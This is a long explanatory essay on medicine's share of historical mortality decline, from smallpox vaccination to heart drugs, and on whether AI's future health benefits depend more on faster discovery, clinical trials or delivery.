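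## The case for medicine, from vaccines to heart drugs

McKeown was largely right that nineteenth-century doctors could cure few of the infections that killed their patients. Defenders of medicine think he was wrong to extend that conclusion to later periods, because effective drugs and most vaccines arrived only toward the end of the years he studied. The death records he used also began around 1848, after vaccination had brought smallpox under control, which was too late to show medicine's greatest early success.

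### Smallpox before 1850

In the mid-eighteenth century, smallpox caused 6 to 10 percent of burials in London and 20 percent in Manchester, according to *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* (Davenport, 2021). Among London's Quakers, who kept unusually good records, it caused nearly half of all deaths between the ages of two and four.

The earliest defense against smallpox was inoculation. A practitioner put matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in the skin, hoping to cause a mild infection that would leave the patient immune. Some patients died, and others passed smallpox on to their neighbors. Vaccination, which Edward Jenner described in 1798, used the much milder cowpox and so could not start a smallpox outbreak.

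Inoculation probably did little to lower national death rates. It never became popular in Sweden, partly because physicians guarded their monopoly on it, as Sköld explains in *The History of Smallpox and Its Prevention in Sweden* (2002). The historian Peter Razzell argued that inoculation reduced smallpox deaths among London's adults and older children after about 1770. Davenport, Boulton and Schwarz replied in *Urban inoculation and the decline of smallpox mortality in eighteenth‐century cities* (2015) that smallpox deaths among young children became more important at the same time, which suggests that smallpox was spreading more widely and infecting people earlier in life. Inoculation may have worked better in southern English villages, some of which inoculated everyone at once when an outbreak threatened.

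The evidence for vaccination is much stronger. Sweden began vaccinating at the end of 1801, and smallpox deaths dropped sharply. Parish clergy promoted the vaccine, and church assistants were the most common vaccinators, often without pay. In 1816 the king made vaccination compulsory for children under two, and over the next few years more than 73 percent of children received it. Sköld found that vaccination rates were highest in the counties with the most clergy, but had almost no relation to the number of physicians and surgeons.

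Ager, Worm Hansen and Sandholt Jensen (2014), in *Fertility and early-life mortality*, tested vaccination's effect on infants using records from 777 Swedish parishes. Infant mortality fell most where smallpox had been worst, as expected if vaccination saved lives. A county with smallpox mortality one standard deviation above average before 1801 had about 20 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births afterward, relative to an average county. The high-smallpox counties had not been improving faster before 1801, so an earlier trend is less likely to explain the result. The same method found no clear benefit from inoculation.

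That study compares counties, so it does not give vaccination's share of the national decline. Sweden's death records allow a rough estimate. *What is the case fatality rate of smallpox?* (Schneider and Davenport, 2025) reports that smallpox caused 8.3 percent of Swedish deaths between 1776 and 1800. About 26 of every 1,000 Swedes died each year then, so smallpox killed about 2.2 per 1,000. By the 1840s the overall death rate had fallen to about 21 per 1,000. If vaccination had prevented all the smallpox deaths and everyone it saved was still alive, it would account for about two-fifths of that fall. If a third of those people had died of something else by then, the share would be just under 30 percent.

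These shares would be higher if the comparison ended in the 1820s, because smallpox declined quickly and other causes of death declined later. They would also be higher if smallpox had killed 20 to 30 percent of the people it infected, as historians often state. Schneider and Davenport show that the fatality rate in Sweden must have been lower, because almost every child caught smallpox but only about 7 percent of people died of it. They estimate a rate of 8 to 10 percent.

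England has no national smallpox figures from before 1837, so its share there is harder to estimate. Davenport thinks vaccination probably explains much of the improvement in child survival in market towns and among London Quakers. But the largest gains for infants in English towns came in the first month of life, when babies still had some of their mothers' immunity to smallpox. Longer breastfeeding and healthier mothers are more likely explanations for those gains.

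Better food does not explain the decline of smallpox. *The first stages of the mortality transition in England* (Davenport 2015) points out that the disease could kill well-fed adults as easily as hungry ones. It was also less infectious than measles, so vaccinating about 80 percent of people was enough to stop its spread, compared with about 95 percent for measles. By 1850 smallpox caused just over 1 percent of English deaths.

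The protection from vaccination wore off, which doctors did not know until the 1830s, and smallpox increasingly killed adults. People aged ten or older made up about 5 percent of Swedish smallpox deaths around 1800 and about half by the early 1870s.

### Sulfa drugs and penicillin

Sulfa drugs, the first medicines that worked against a wide range of bacterial infections, came into general use in the United States in 1937. In *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (2010), Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith compared deaths from diseases that the drugs could treat to deaths from diseases that they could not, such as tuberculosis. A sudden improvement in incomes or hygiene should have made deaths fall faster in both groups, while the drugs should have done so only for the treatable diseases.

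Deaths from the diseases that sulfa drugs could treat fell much faster after 1937. Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that by 1943 the drugs had reduced maternal deaths by 24 to 36 percent, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 percent and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65 percent. The drugs reduced overall mortality by 2 to 3 percent and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. White Americans benefited more than Black Americans.

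Sulfa drugs account for roughly an eighth to a fifth of the 3.3 years or so that American life expectancy rose between 1937 and 1943, but only 2 or 3 percent of the roughly 24 years it rose between 1900 and 1973. The second share, for sulfa drugs alone, is close to the 3.5 percent that McKinlay and McKinlay gave as an upper limit for several drugs and vaccines combined, which suggests that their limit was too low.

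Penicillin followed in the 1940s, but it reached Italian civilians in large quantities only after the Second World War. *Technological Progress and Health Convergence* (Marcella Alsan, Vincenzo Atella and colleagues, 2021) studies the effects of its sudden arrival there and finds that it reduced deaths from infectious disease and narrowed the differences between Italian regions. Penicillin seems to have helped most where infections had been killing the most people, rather than mainly in the richer regions. Sulfa drugs, by contrast, had helped white Americans more than other Americans.

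### McKeown's argument with Dutch data

In *The Contribution of Medical Care to Mortality Decline* (1996), Mackenbach re-examined McKeown's argument using Dutch records. He compared the yearly change in death rates before and after antibiotics arrived, leaving out the war years.

| Cause of death | Yearly change, 1921–39 | Yearly change, 1947–68 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacillary dysentery | +5% | −19% |
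| Tuberculosis | −6% | −16% |
| Scarlet fever | −3% | −13% |
| Infection after childbirth | −1% | −11% |
| Pneumonia | −4% | −5% |
| Typhoid | −10% | −2% |
| All infectious diseases | −4% | −10% |
| All other diseases | −1% | 0% |

Living standards probably don't explain the faster decline, because Dutch food supplies and housing did not start improving faster after the war. Public health measures could have contributed to the fall in tuberculosis, since the Netherlands introduced milk pasteurization in 1940 and mass X-ray screening in 1949. But tuberculosis deaths fell much faster than new cases, so a larger share of patients must have been surviving.

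The table does not measure the full effect of the drugs. If a new drug cuts pneumonia deaths by a quarter within two years, the death rate may then go back to falling at its old pace. The yearly change would be almost the same before and after the drop, even though the drug had saved many lives. Mackenbach and a colleague found such sudden drops for many infections when antibiotics arrived.

He then estimated medicine's share of the whole decline in Dutch mortality between the late 1870s and 1970. Specific infectious diseases accounted for 46 percent of it, and 14 percent of their decline came after 1946. He assumed that antibiotics caused between 25 and 75 percent of that later part:

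46% × 14% × 25% = 1.6%

46% × 14% × 75% = 4.8%

Antibiotics therefore account for only about 2 to 5 percent of the total. Mackenbach added allowances for earlier treatments, infections recorded under other headings, better surgery and better care around birth. This raised medicine's share to between 4.7 and 18.5 percent.

Most of the difference between those two figures comes from treatments before 1946, such as tuberculosis sanatoriums, and from infections recorded under other headings. Mackenbach assumed that medical care caused 5 to 20 percent of the fall in infectious deaths between 1900 and 1946, but had little evidence for choosing a number. The range therefore depends on reasonable guesses, but even its upper end supports McKeown's view that medical care did not cause most of the decline over that long period.

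Mackenbach also thought this calculation left out some of doctors' contributions. Many sanitary reformers were physicians, and doctors taught parents about hygiene at infant welfare clinics. Crediting medicine with the resulting gains would raise its share, but researchers could just as reasonably credit them to sanitation or the spread of knowledge.

### Fifty years of childhood vaccination

Vaccines have contributed much more to the recent decline in child mortality worldwide. In 1974, the World Health Organization started a program to bring basic vaccines to children in every country. Andrew Shattock and colleagues (2024) modeled its effects in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, published in *The Lancet*. They estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases had prevented 154 million deaths over 50 years, including 101 million among infants. Measles vaccine accounted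 for about 94 million of the 154 million. By their estimate, vaccination produced about 40 percent of the fall in infant mortality globally and 52 percent in Africa.

Shattock and colleagues estimated these figures by combining data on how many children received each vaccine with models of how many would otherwise have died. They compared the actual world with one in which nobody had received any of these vaccines since 1974. Without a measles vaccine, though, governments might have spent more on treating measles, and parents might have kept sick children away from others. Such responses would have saved some of the same lives, so a model that leaves them out overestimates how many lives vaccines saved.

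The models also depend on estimates of what children died of in countries that recorded few causes of death. Measles deaths are especially hard to attribute because victims often die of pneumonia or diarrhea, and because better-fed children are more likely to survive the disease. Either vaccination or better nutrition can therefore prevent the same death, so other causes of the decline could account for more than the 60 percent left over from the 40 percent figure.

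However, there is strong evidence that the vaccines work, and the total would still be very large even if the models were off by a third. Most of the benefit came from delivering vaccines that already existed in 1974, including those against measles, tetanus and whooping cough.

### Heart disease and small babies

By the 1970s, the decline in deaths from infectious disease was no longer the main reason mortality was falling in rich countries. *Causes of Death* (2012), by Lesley Baillie and Emma Hawe of the Office of Health Economics, extended McKeown's analysis of England and Wales. Infectious diseases accounted for two-thirds of the fall in mortality between 1901 and 1971, but about a fifth between 1971 and 2007, when cardiovascular disease accounted for almost half.

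Cutler and Meara found a similar change in the United States. According to NBER's summary of their work, the main new sources of improvement after 1960 were fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease among older people and better survival of babies with low birth weight. Medical care is the most likely reason more of these babies survived. Hospitals developed intensive care units that could keep premature infants warm, fed and breathing, whereas better living conditions would mainly have reduced the number of babies born too small.

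The causes of the decline in heart disease are more disputed. Americans smoked more than 4,000 cigarettes per person in 1960, and consumption later fell by more than half. Doctors also gained drugs for high blood pressure and cholesterol, coronary care units, bypass surgery and better treatment for heart attacks.

Earl Ford and colleagues (2007) tried to separate these causes in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*. The age-adjusted death rate from coronary heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, fell by about half over those two decades. About 342,000 fewer Americans died of it in 2000 than would have at 1980 rates.

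For each treatment, Ford and colleagues multiplied the number of patients by the share who received it, their risk of dying and the reduction in that risk found in clinical trials. Suppose 100,000 people have a heart condition, 10 percent of them would die within a year without treatment, and a drug cuts that risk by a fifth. If 80 percent take the drug, it prevents 1,600 deaths that year. For risk factors such as smoking, they combined the change in each factor across the population with studies of how strongly it affects heart disease.

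"Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000" (Ford et al., 2007) attributes about 47 percent of the decline in coronary deaths to treatment and 44 percent to changes in risk factors. Lower cholesterol accounted for 24 percent, lower blood pressure for 20 percent, less smoking for 12 percent and more exercise for 5 percent, but rising body weight and diabetes offset 18 percentage points of these gains. The model left about 9 percent of the decline unexplained.

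The near-equal split depends on how researchers classify prevention. A pill and a better diet can both lower cholesterol, and people often change their diet because a doctor tells them to. Drugs may also work less well in ordinary patients than in trials, whose participants tend to be younger and have fewer other illnesses. The model suggests that treatment and prevention both mattered a great deal, but it cannot reliably show which mattered more.

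American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. In *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care To US Life Expectancy Changes, 1990-2015*, Jason Buxbaum and colleagues (2020) considered all causes of death and identified the 12 conditions that had changed life expectancy most. They then used published research to estimate what had caused each change. They attributed 44 percent of the overall gain to public health, 35 percent to drugs and 13 percent to other medical care. Other or unknown factors lowered life expectancy by an amount equal to 7 percent of the gain, and the remaining 15 percent came from conditions outside those 12. Fewer deaths from heart disease raised life expectancy the most, and drug overdoses lowered it the most.

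Medical care therefore gets about half of the credit in both studies. Their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be, because both rely on earlier research into the same treatments and risk factors. Huetsch and colleagues used a very different economic model and credited modern medicine with only about a quarter of the gain in adult life expectancy between 1940 and 2020. Their period includes decades when doctors could do little for heart disease, which may explain part of the difference.

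### Lichtenberg's larger claim

The economist Frank Lichtenberg has long argued that new medical technology deserves much more credit for the decline in mortality. Lichtenberg and Krstovski (2023) concluded in *The impact of biomedical innovation on U.S. mortality, 1999-2019* that American mortality would not have fallen at all over those two decades without biomedical innovation. The age-adjusted death rate, excluding accidents, suicide and homicide, fell by about 20 percent in that period.

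Lichtenberg and Krstovski measured innovation through the subject terms that librarians attach to medical articles, dating each term by the year it first appeared in the database. If articles about one disease increasingly use recent terms while articles about another keep using old ones, they infer that the first disease has had more innovation. Using 27 million articles on more than 800 diseases, they found that early deaths fell more for the diseases with more innovation, and that the relationship was strongest after a delay of 12 years.

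A delay of about that length is plausible, since Lichtenberg and Krstovski also found that prescriptions for a drug rise most about ten years after articles mention it. But new terms are an indirect measure of better treatment. Researchers can write hundreds of articles about a newly discovered gene without helping a single patient. Other factors may also have reduced deaths from the diseases that attracted the most new research. Less smoking, for example, lowers deaths from heart disease and lung cancer, both of which researchers study intensively. Lichtenberg and Krstovski recognize that changes in how many people get each disease could affect their results.

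A bigger problem is using differences between diseases to explain the whole decline. Suppose deaths fall by 30 percent for a disease with a lot of innovation and by 10 percent for one with little. The comparison suggests that the extra innovation caused the extra 20 points. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if innovation stopped for every disease at once, which never occurs in the data. The method also removes any change that affects all diseases equally, such as a general rise in education, so it cannot measure how much such changes contributed.

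Lichtenberg's earlier work has drawn similar criticism. In *Do New Drugs Increase Life Expectancy?*, Dean Baker and Adriane Fugh-Berman (2009) argued that the conclusions of his study comparing American states rested on doubtful statistical assumptions.

Even if the new estimate is right, other things may also have improved health. Lichtenberg and Krstovski think less smoking and more education probably lowered mortality, while obesity and chronic illness raised it. If those influences roughly canceled out, mortality would have stayed level without innovation. Their method may also miss some benefits, such as strokes prevented by a new drug for high blood pressure. Still, the estimates by Ford and Buxbaum are easier to believe because they start from treatments tested on patients.

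### Differences by period, age and country

Medicine's share of the decline in mortality has risen and fallen over time. It was probably substantial in the early nineteenth century because of smallpox vaccination, then small until the 1930s, during a period when mortality from other infections fell before doctors could treat most of them. It grew again with antibiotics and reached perhaps half in the United States after 1980.

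A. F. Lever explained in *The Lancet* in 1977 why averaging over such different periods can mislead. Clean water and better housing arrived when mortality was high, whereas antibiotics arrived when it was already low. He compared the mistake to concluding that the bow is a better weapon than the rifle because English archers did better at Agincourt than English riflemen did on the Somme.

Mackenbach's figures for the Netherlands after 1950 support Lever's point. He and his colleagues identified causes of death that doctors had become able to prevent or treat, including infections, appendicitis, high blood pressure and complications of birth. Between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, falling mortality from these causes added about four years to women's life expectancy, two-thirds of their total gain. For men it added almost three years, but their life expectancy rose by only 1.9 years because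 deaths from other causes increased. Medical care was probably not responsible for all of the decline in deaths from the treatable causes. But the list left out coronary heart disease, so it missed some of medicine's benefits.

The ages at which medicine saves lives have also changed. The smallpox vaccine mostly saved young children, while sulfa drugs and penicillin helped people of all ages. Since 1960, heart treatments have mainly helped older adults, who have fewer years to gain. Medicine can therefore account for a growing share of the decline in mortality even as each life it saves adds less to average life expectancy.

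Measles vaccine accounts for almost none of the long decline in American mortality but a large part of the recent decline in poor countries. Just before the vaccine became available in 1963, measles killed only about 400 to 500 Americans a year, because most children who caught it were well fed and could get medical care. Worldwide, it was still killing more than two million people a year around 1980.

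## The view that AI's health gains will come from new discoveries

Two detailed studies attribute about half of the recent gains in American survival to medical care. If AI can greatly speed up medical research, it might save many lives. The best-known case for this view is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted that AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century."

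### From one discovery a year to a century of progress

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast begin only when someone has built "powerful AI," meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such a system could exist as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

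Many biologists doubted that AI would help them much, since it could analyze their data but not produce better data. Amodei replied that they should think of powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, run them through lab robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to measure things.

He then argued that most advances in biology follow from a few major discoveries. Many of these are general tools, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, or CAR-T, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He estimated that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that together these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field.

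Amodei thinks a shortage of talent limits the rate of such discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes in small projects that nobody expected to succeed. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Scientists had known about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Because many discoveries don't depend on one another, a larger number of brilliant researchers could pursue them at the same time.

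He concluded from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. At ten a year, AI would make 50 to 100 of them in 5 to 10 years, while human researchers would need 50 to 100 years. He was very skeptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and cells and animals take time to grow.

Amodei presents these numbers as guesses, and his evidence about talent comes from discoveries that worked. In hindsight we can see what someone could have done with CRISPR in 1990, but it is much harder to know how many equally promising ideas would have led nowhere. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and more money. His best evidence that AI can supply the talent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It did far better than decades of human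 work on the problem, but it is much narrower than the AI he has in mind.

Even if AI makes discoveries ten times as fast, patients won't get each treatment ten times as soon. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to find and another ten to develop and test. If AI cuts the search to one year, the total falls only from 20 years to 11, and testing now limits the speed of the whole process. Companies could test ten times as many treatments at once, so patients would eventually get far more of them, but the first would still take 11 years. Amodei's forecast of benefits within 5 to 10 years therefore depends on faster testing too.

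### The diseases and lifespans he forecasts

Amodei expects AI to make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's disease and most genetic diseases, and treat heart disease and diabetes much better. He says that he used no rigorous method and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

He thinks AI could reduce both cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95 percent or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, which he says puts most cancer on course to disappear this century. But at that pace, death rates would fall by about 87 percent in a century, and the 95 percent reduction he thinks possible would take nearly 150 years.

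He also expects the human lifespan to double to 150 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling "on trend." He accepts that the last doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, while the next would require slowing aging itself. The two doublings are therefore not directly comparable. He cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and turtles that live for 200 years, as evidence that a much longer lifespan is possible. These examples show that lifespan varies between species and can change in some animals, but they are weak evidence about what drugs could do in people.

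Amodei says little about how new medicines would reach patients in rich countries, because he thinks medicine already has an unusually good record of doing this. Fear and regulation held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, but medicines, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used." If he is right, discovering medicines matters much more than getting them to patients. He gives no figures for how long past medicines took to reach the people who needed them, so the claim still has to be tested.

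He is more confident that AI can invent new technologies than that it can reduce inequality or make poor countries richer, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way. But he is more hopeful about health, and guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Some discoveries would make delivery easier. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose would need fewer clinic visits. Scientists might also wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria by using gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population.

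### Later statements by AI company leaders

Other heads of AI companies have made similar forecasts with less supporting argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the White House in January 2025 that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. Three months later Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be possible within about a decade. All three run companies that benefit when people believe such forecasts.

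In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI would probably arrive if recent trends continued for another year or two. He still thought biomedicine would probably be its biggest humanitarian benefit, but he had become more worried about regulation. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or its European counterpart. He warned that, without reform, AI would "jam or overload" the system.

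If each drug takes seven or eight years, only those that enter the process in the first two or three years after powerful AI arrives would reach patients within the ten years of Amodei's original timetable. He expects drugs that work very well to move faster, and he wants regulators to prepare for them.

In August 2026, Dario Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world." *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine but said he would avoid empty promises until there were real achievements. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he added that most people now find it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer, and that "actually curing cancer" would win their trust.

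### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

The FDA has not yet approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on November 18. Drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates.

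| Drug | Condition | Role of AI | Results so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations helped assess over 13,000 compounds | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Generative AI identified the target and designed the molecule | Lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
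| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | AI helped optimize an antibody | Phase 3 trials under way | Phase 3 results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that it cleared the skin completely in 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent for Sotyktu, an existing pill that acts on the same protein. The improvement is substantial, but psoriasis causes few deaths, so the drug will do little for life expectancy.

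It is also debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI discovery. Reuters called it "AI-crafted" in *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025), but scientists already knew about the protein it blocks. Peter Tummino, the head of research at Nimbus, the company that found the drug, dislikes the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020. Whatever time AI saved in the search, if the FDA approves the drug in early 2027, that will still be about seven years after it was identified.

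Rentosertib is a better example of what Amodei has in mind, because AI helped find both the molecule and a target that, according to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had linked to this kind of scarring before. But the encouraging results come from a trial that treated only 71 patients for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to enroll about 320 patients at 47 centers in China. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), the main outcome is how much lung capacity patients lose over 52 weeks. The trial may therefore not show whether they live longer.

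Some AI-designed drugs have already failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the treatment did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). AI-designed drugs have so far passed phase 1 more often than other drugs, but Bilodeau cautions that this advantage may not last. Phase 1 mostly shows whether a drug is safe enough to continue testing, and many drugs fail later because they don't work.

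Even a large improvement in phase 1 would have a limited effect on overall success. About 70 percent of drugs pass that phase, and about 10 percent of those that enter trials eventually succeed. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate to 90 percent and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would rise only to about 13 percent.

Companies developed these drugs with much weaker AI than Amodei describes, so the drugs are not a fair test of the compressed 21st century. They do show how long the later stages still take.

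### The dispute over clinical trials

AI's recent success in mathematics supports Amodei's claim that it can supply rare talent. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

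Researchers can verify a mathematical proof from the proof alone, but to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks, they have to follow the people who take it, often for many years. Even if AI became as good at biology as it is at mathematics, researchers would still have to wait for those results.

Amodei expected this objection in 2024. He argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. Suppose 20 percent of patients with a disease die within a year. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 12,000 patients to show that a drug reduces this to 18 percent. Showing a reduction to 10 percent takes only about 400 patients, which makes recruitment much faster and cheaper.

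His main example was the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which won approval in about nine months. He thought two months would have been enough, and that an effective new drug might take about a year from start to finish. He later repeated the one-year figure for clinical trials in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Ruxandra Teslo responded in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit patients, ship supplies, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug to affect people's health. In the example above, the better drug needs far fewer patients, but researchers would still plan to follow each one for a year. They can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, but Teslo doesn't think this solves the general problem.

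In the rentosertib trial, each patient takes the drug or a placebo for one year, but the main results are not due until about three years after the first patient started. Most of the other two years probably go to finding patients.

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests of osteoporosis drugs on rats predict unusually well what will happen in people. About 84 percent of phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Companies would probably be testing more if better prediction were enough to speed up development.

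She blames the cost of proving that the drugs work. Fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Amodei could correctly reply that a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a much smaller trial, but researchers would still have to wait for enough fractures in the comparison group, and these would accumulate more slowly with fewer patients.

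Both sides are partly right, because the wait for trial results depends on the disease. Covid-19 was spreading so quickly during the vaccine trials that a difference between the groups appeared within months. Advanced pancreatic cancer kills quickly, so researchers can soon see whether a treatment extends survival. In August 2026 the FDA approved a drug for it that had doubled overall survival, according to pharmaphorum's *Revolution's ASCO showstopper gets FDA greenlight* (2026). One-year trials are plausible for diseases like these if the drugs work very well, but much less plausible for diseases that develop over decades.

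Companies also prefer to invest where trials are short. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumors. The FDA usually accepts early signs of benefit for blood cancers, but only about half the time for solid tumors. If AI makes drugs cheaper to find but not to test, companies may develop many more treatments for fast-moving cancers and few for slow diseases that kill more people.

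Researchers can shorten a long trial by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. They can measure bone density, for example, instead of waiting for fractures. Amodei wants regulators to prepare standards for surrogates that AI helps develop, and for computer models that could replace some animal tests or comparison groups. Teslo also wants more surrogates and thinks AI could help find them. But it took 12 years to get bone density accepted as an endpoint, mainly because companies held the trial data separately, nobody had much incentive to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and unclear.

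Most current AI systems for predicting which drugs will work learn mainly from data on animals and cells in a dish, which are imperfect guides to human biology. Better predictions require more data from people, which come from trials. Teslo therefore wants the United States to make small early trials easier to start. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most such trials without a separate review by the national regulator, and people in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast.

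Aging is the hardest case, because a trial that measured survival directly would have to follow large numbers of people for decades. Amodei thinks the greatest need may be a reliable biomarker, such as a blood test, that shows how fast someone is aging. But a drug designed to improve the test result might do so without helping anyone live longer, and the surest way to find out is to follow treated people until many have died. Amodei concedes in a footnote that even if AI did double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it by then.

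## The view that AI's health gains depend on delivery

A treatment that passes its trials still has to reach the people who need it. Amodei thinks medicine usually does this well. People who disagree tend to conflate three independent claims: that institutions adopt AI slowly, that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work, and that health gains depend on clinics, staff, supplies, money and trust. For example, a hospital could adopt AI within a month and still have too few nurses.

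### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide whether to use the products, and organizations, habits and laws gradually adjust. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

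Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. One of their examples is a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

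Doctors have adopted chatbots faster than this example might suggest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. By 2026, two-thirds of hospital physicians in one survey used AI in their clinical work.

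But heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily relieve a staff shortage. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Ethan Zuckerman pointed out in Prospect (2025) that the clinic has 55 percent more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them, a view he has since withdrawn.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that rapid advances in AI do not count against their view, because they expect its effects to be slow either way. This is consistent, but it leaves few ways to prove them wrong in the short run. Slow adoption also would not show that delivery matters more than discovery, because it would delay the benefits of both new drugs and better clinics.

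### Automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI company leaders overrate research. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. By their estimate, private and public research spending each contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, or roughly a fifth of the growth together. More equipment and buildings per worker accounted for about half. They conclude that AI would add more to the economy by doing ordinary jobs than by doing science.

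Erdil and Barnett's calculation measures economic output rather than survival. A measles vaccination adds little to national output even when it saves a child's life, so research could explain a fifth of productivity growth and a much larger share of the fall in deaths. Preston credited rising incomes with only 10 to 25 percent of the mid-century gain in life expectancy. Research did not produce all of the rest, but its share of the gain could be far larger than Erdil and Barnett's figures imply.

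In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) applied the argument to health. Penicillin remained a laboratory curiosity from 1928 until the 1940s, when engineers used wartime experience of making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber in bulk to mass-produce it. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925 at any price, because MRI needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers. Barnett and his coauthors expect future medicine to depend on industries that do not exist yet, and want AI to supply the labor to build them.

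These are good examples of discoveries that had to wait for industry. However, Barnett and colleagues are mainly interested in extending lives past 120, with technologies such as molecular repair of cells. Factories can already make vaccines and blood pressure pills in huge quantities, so a larger economy would help the people who lack them mostly by giving them, or their governments, more money to spend. Barnett and his two colleagues also run Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI that automates software work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation.

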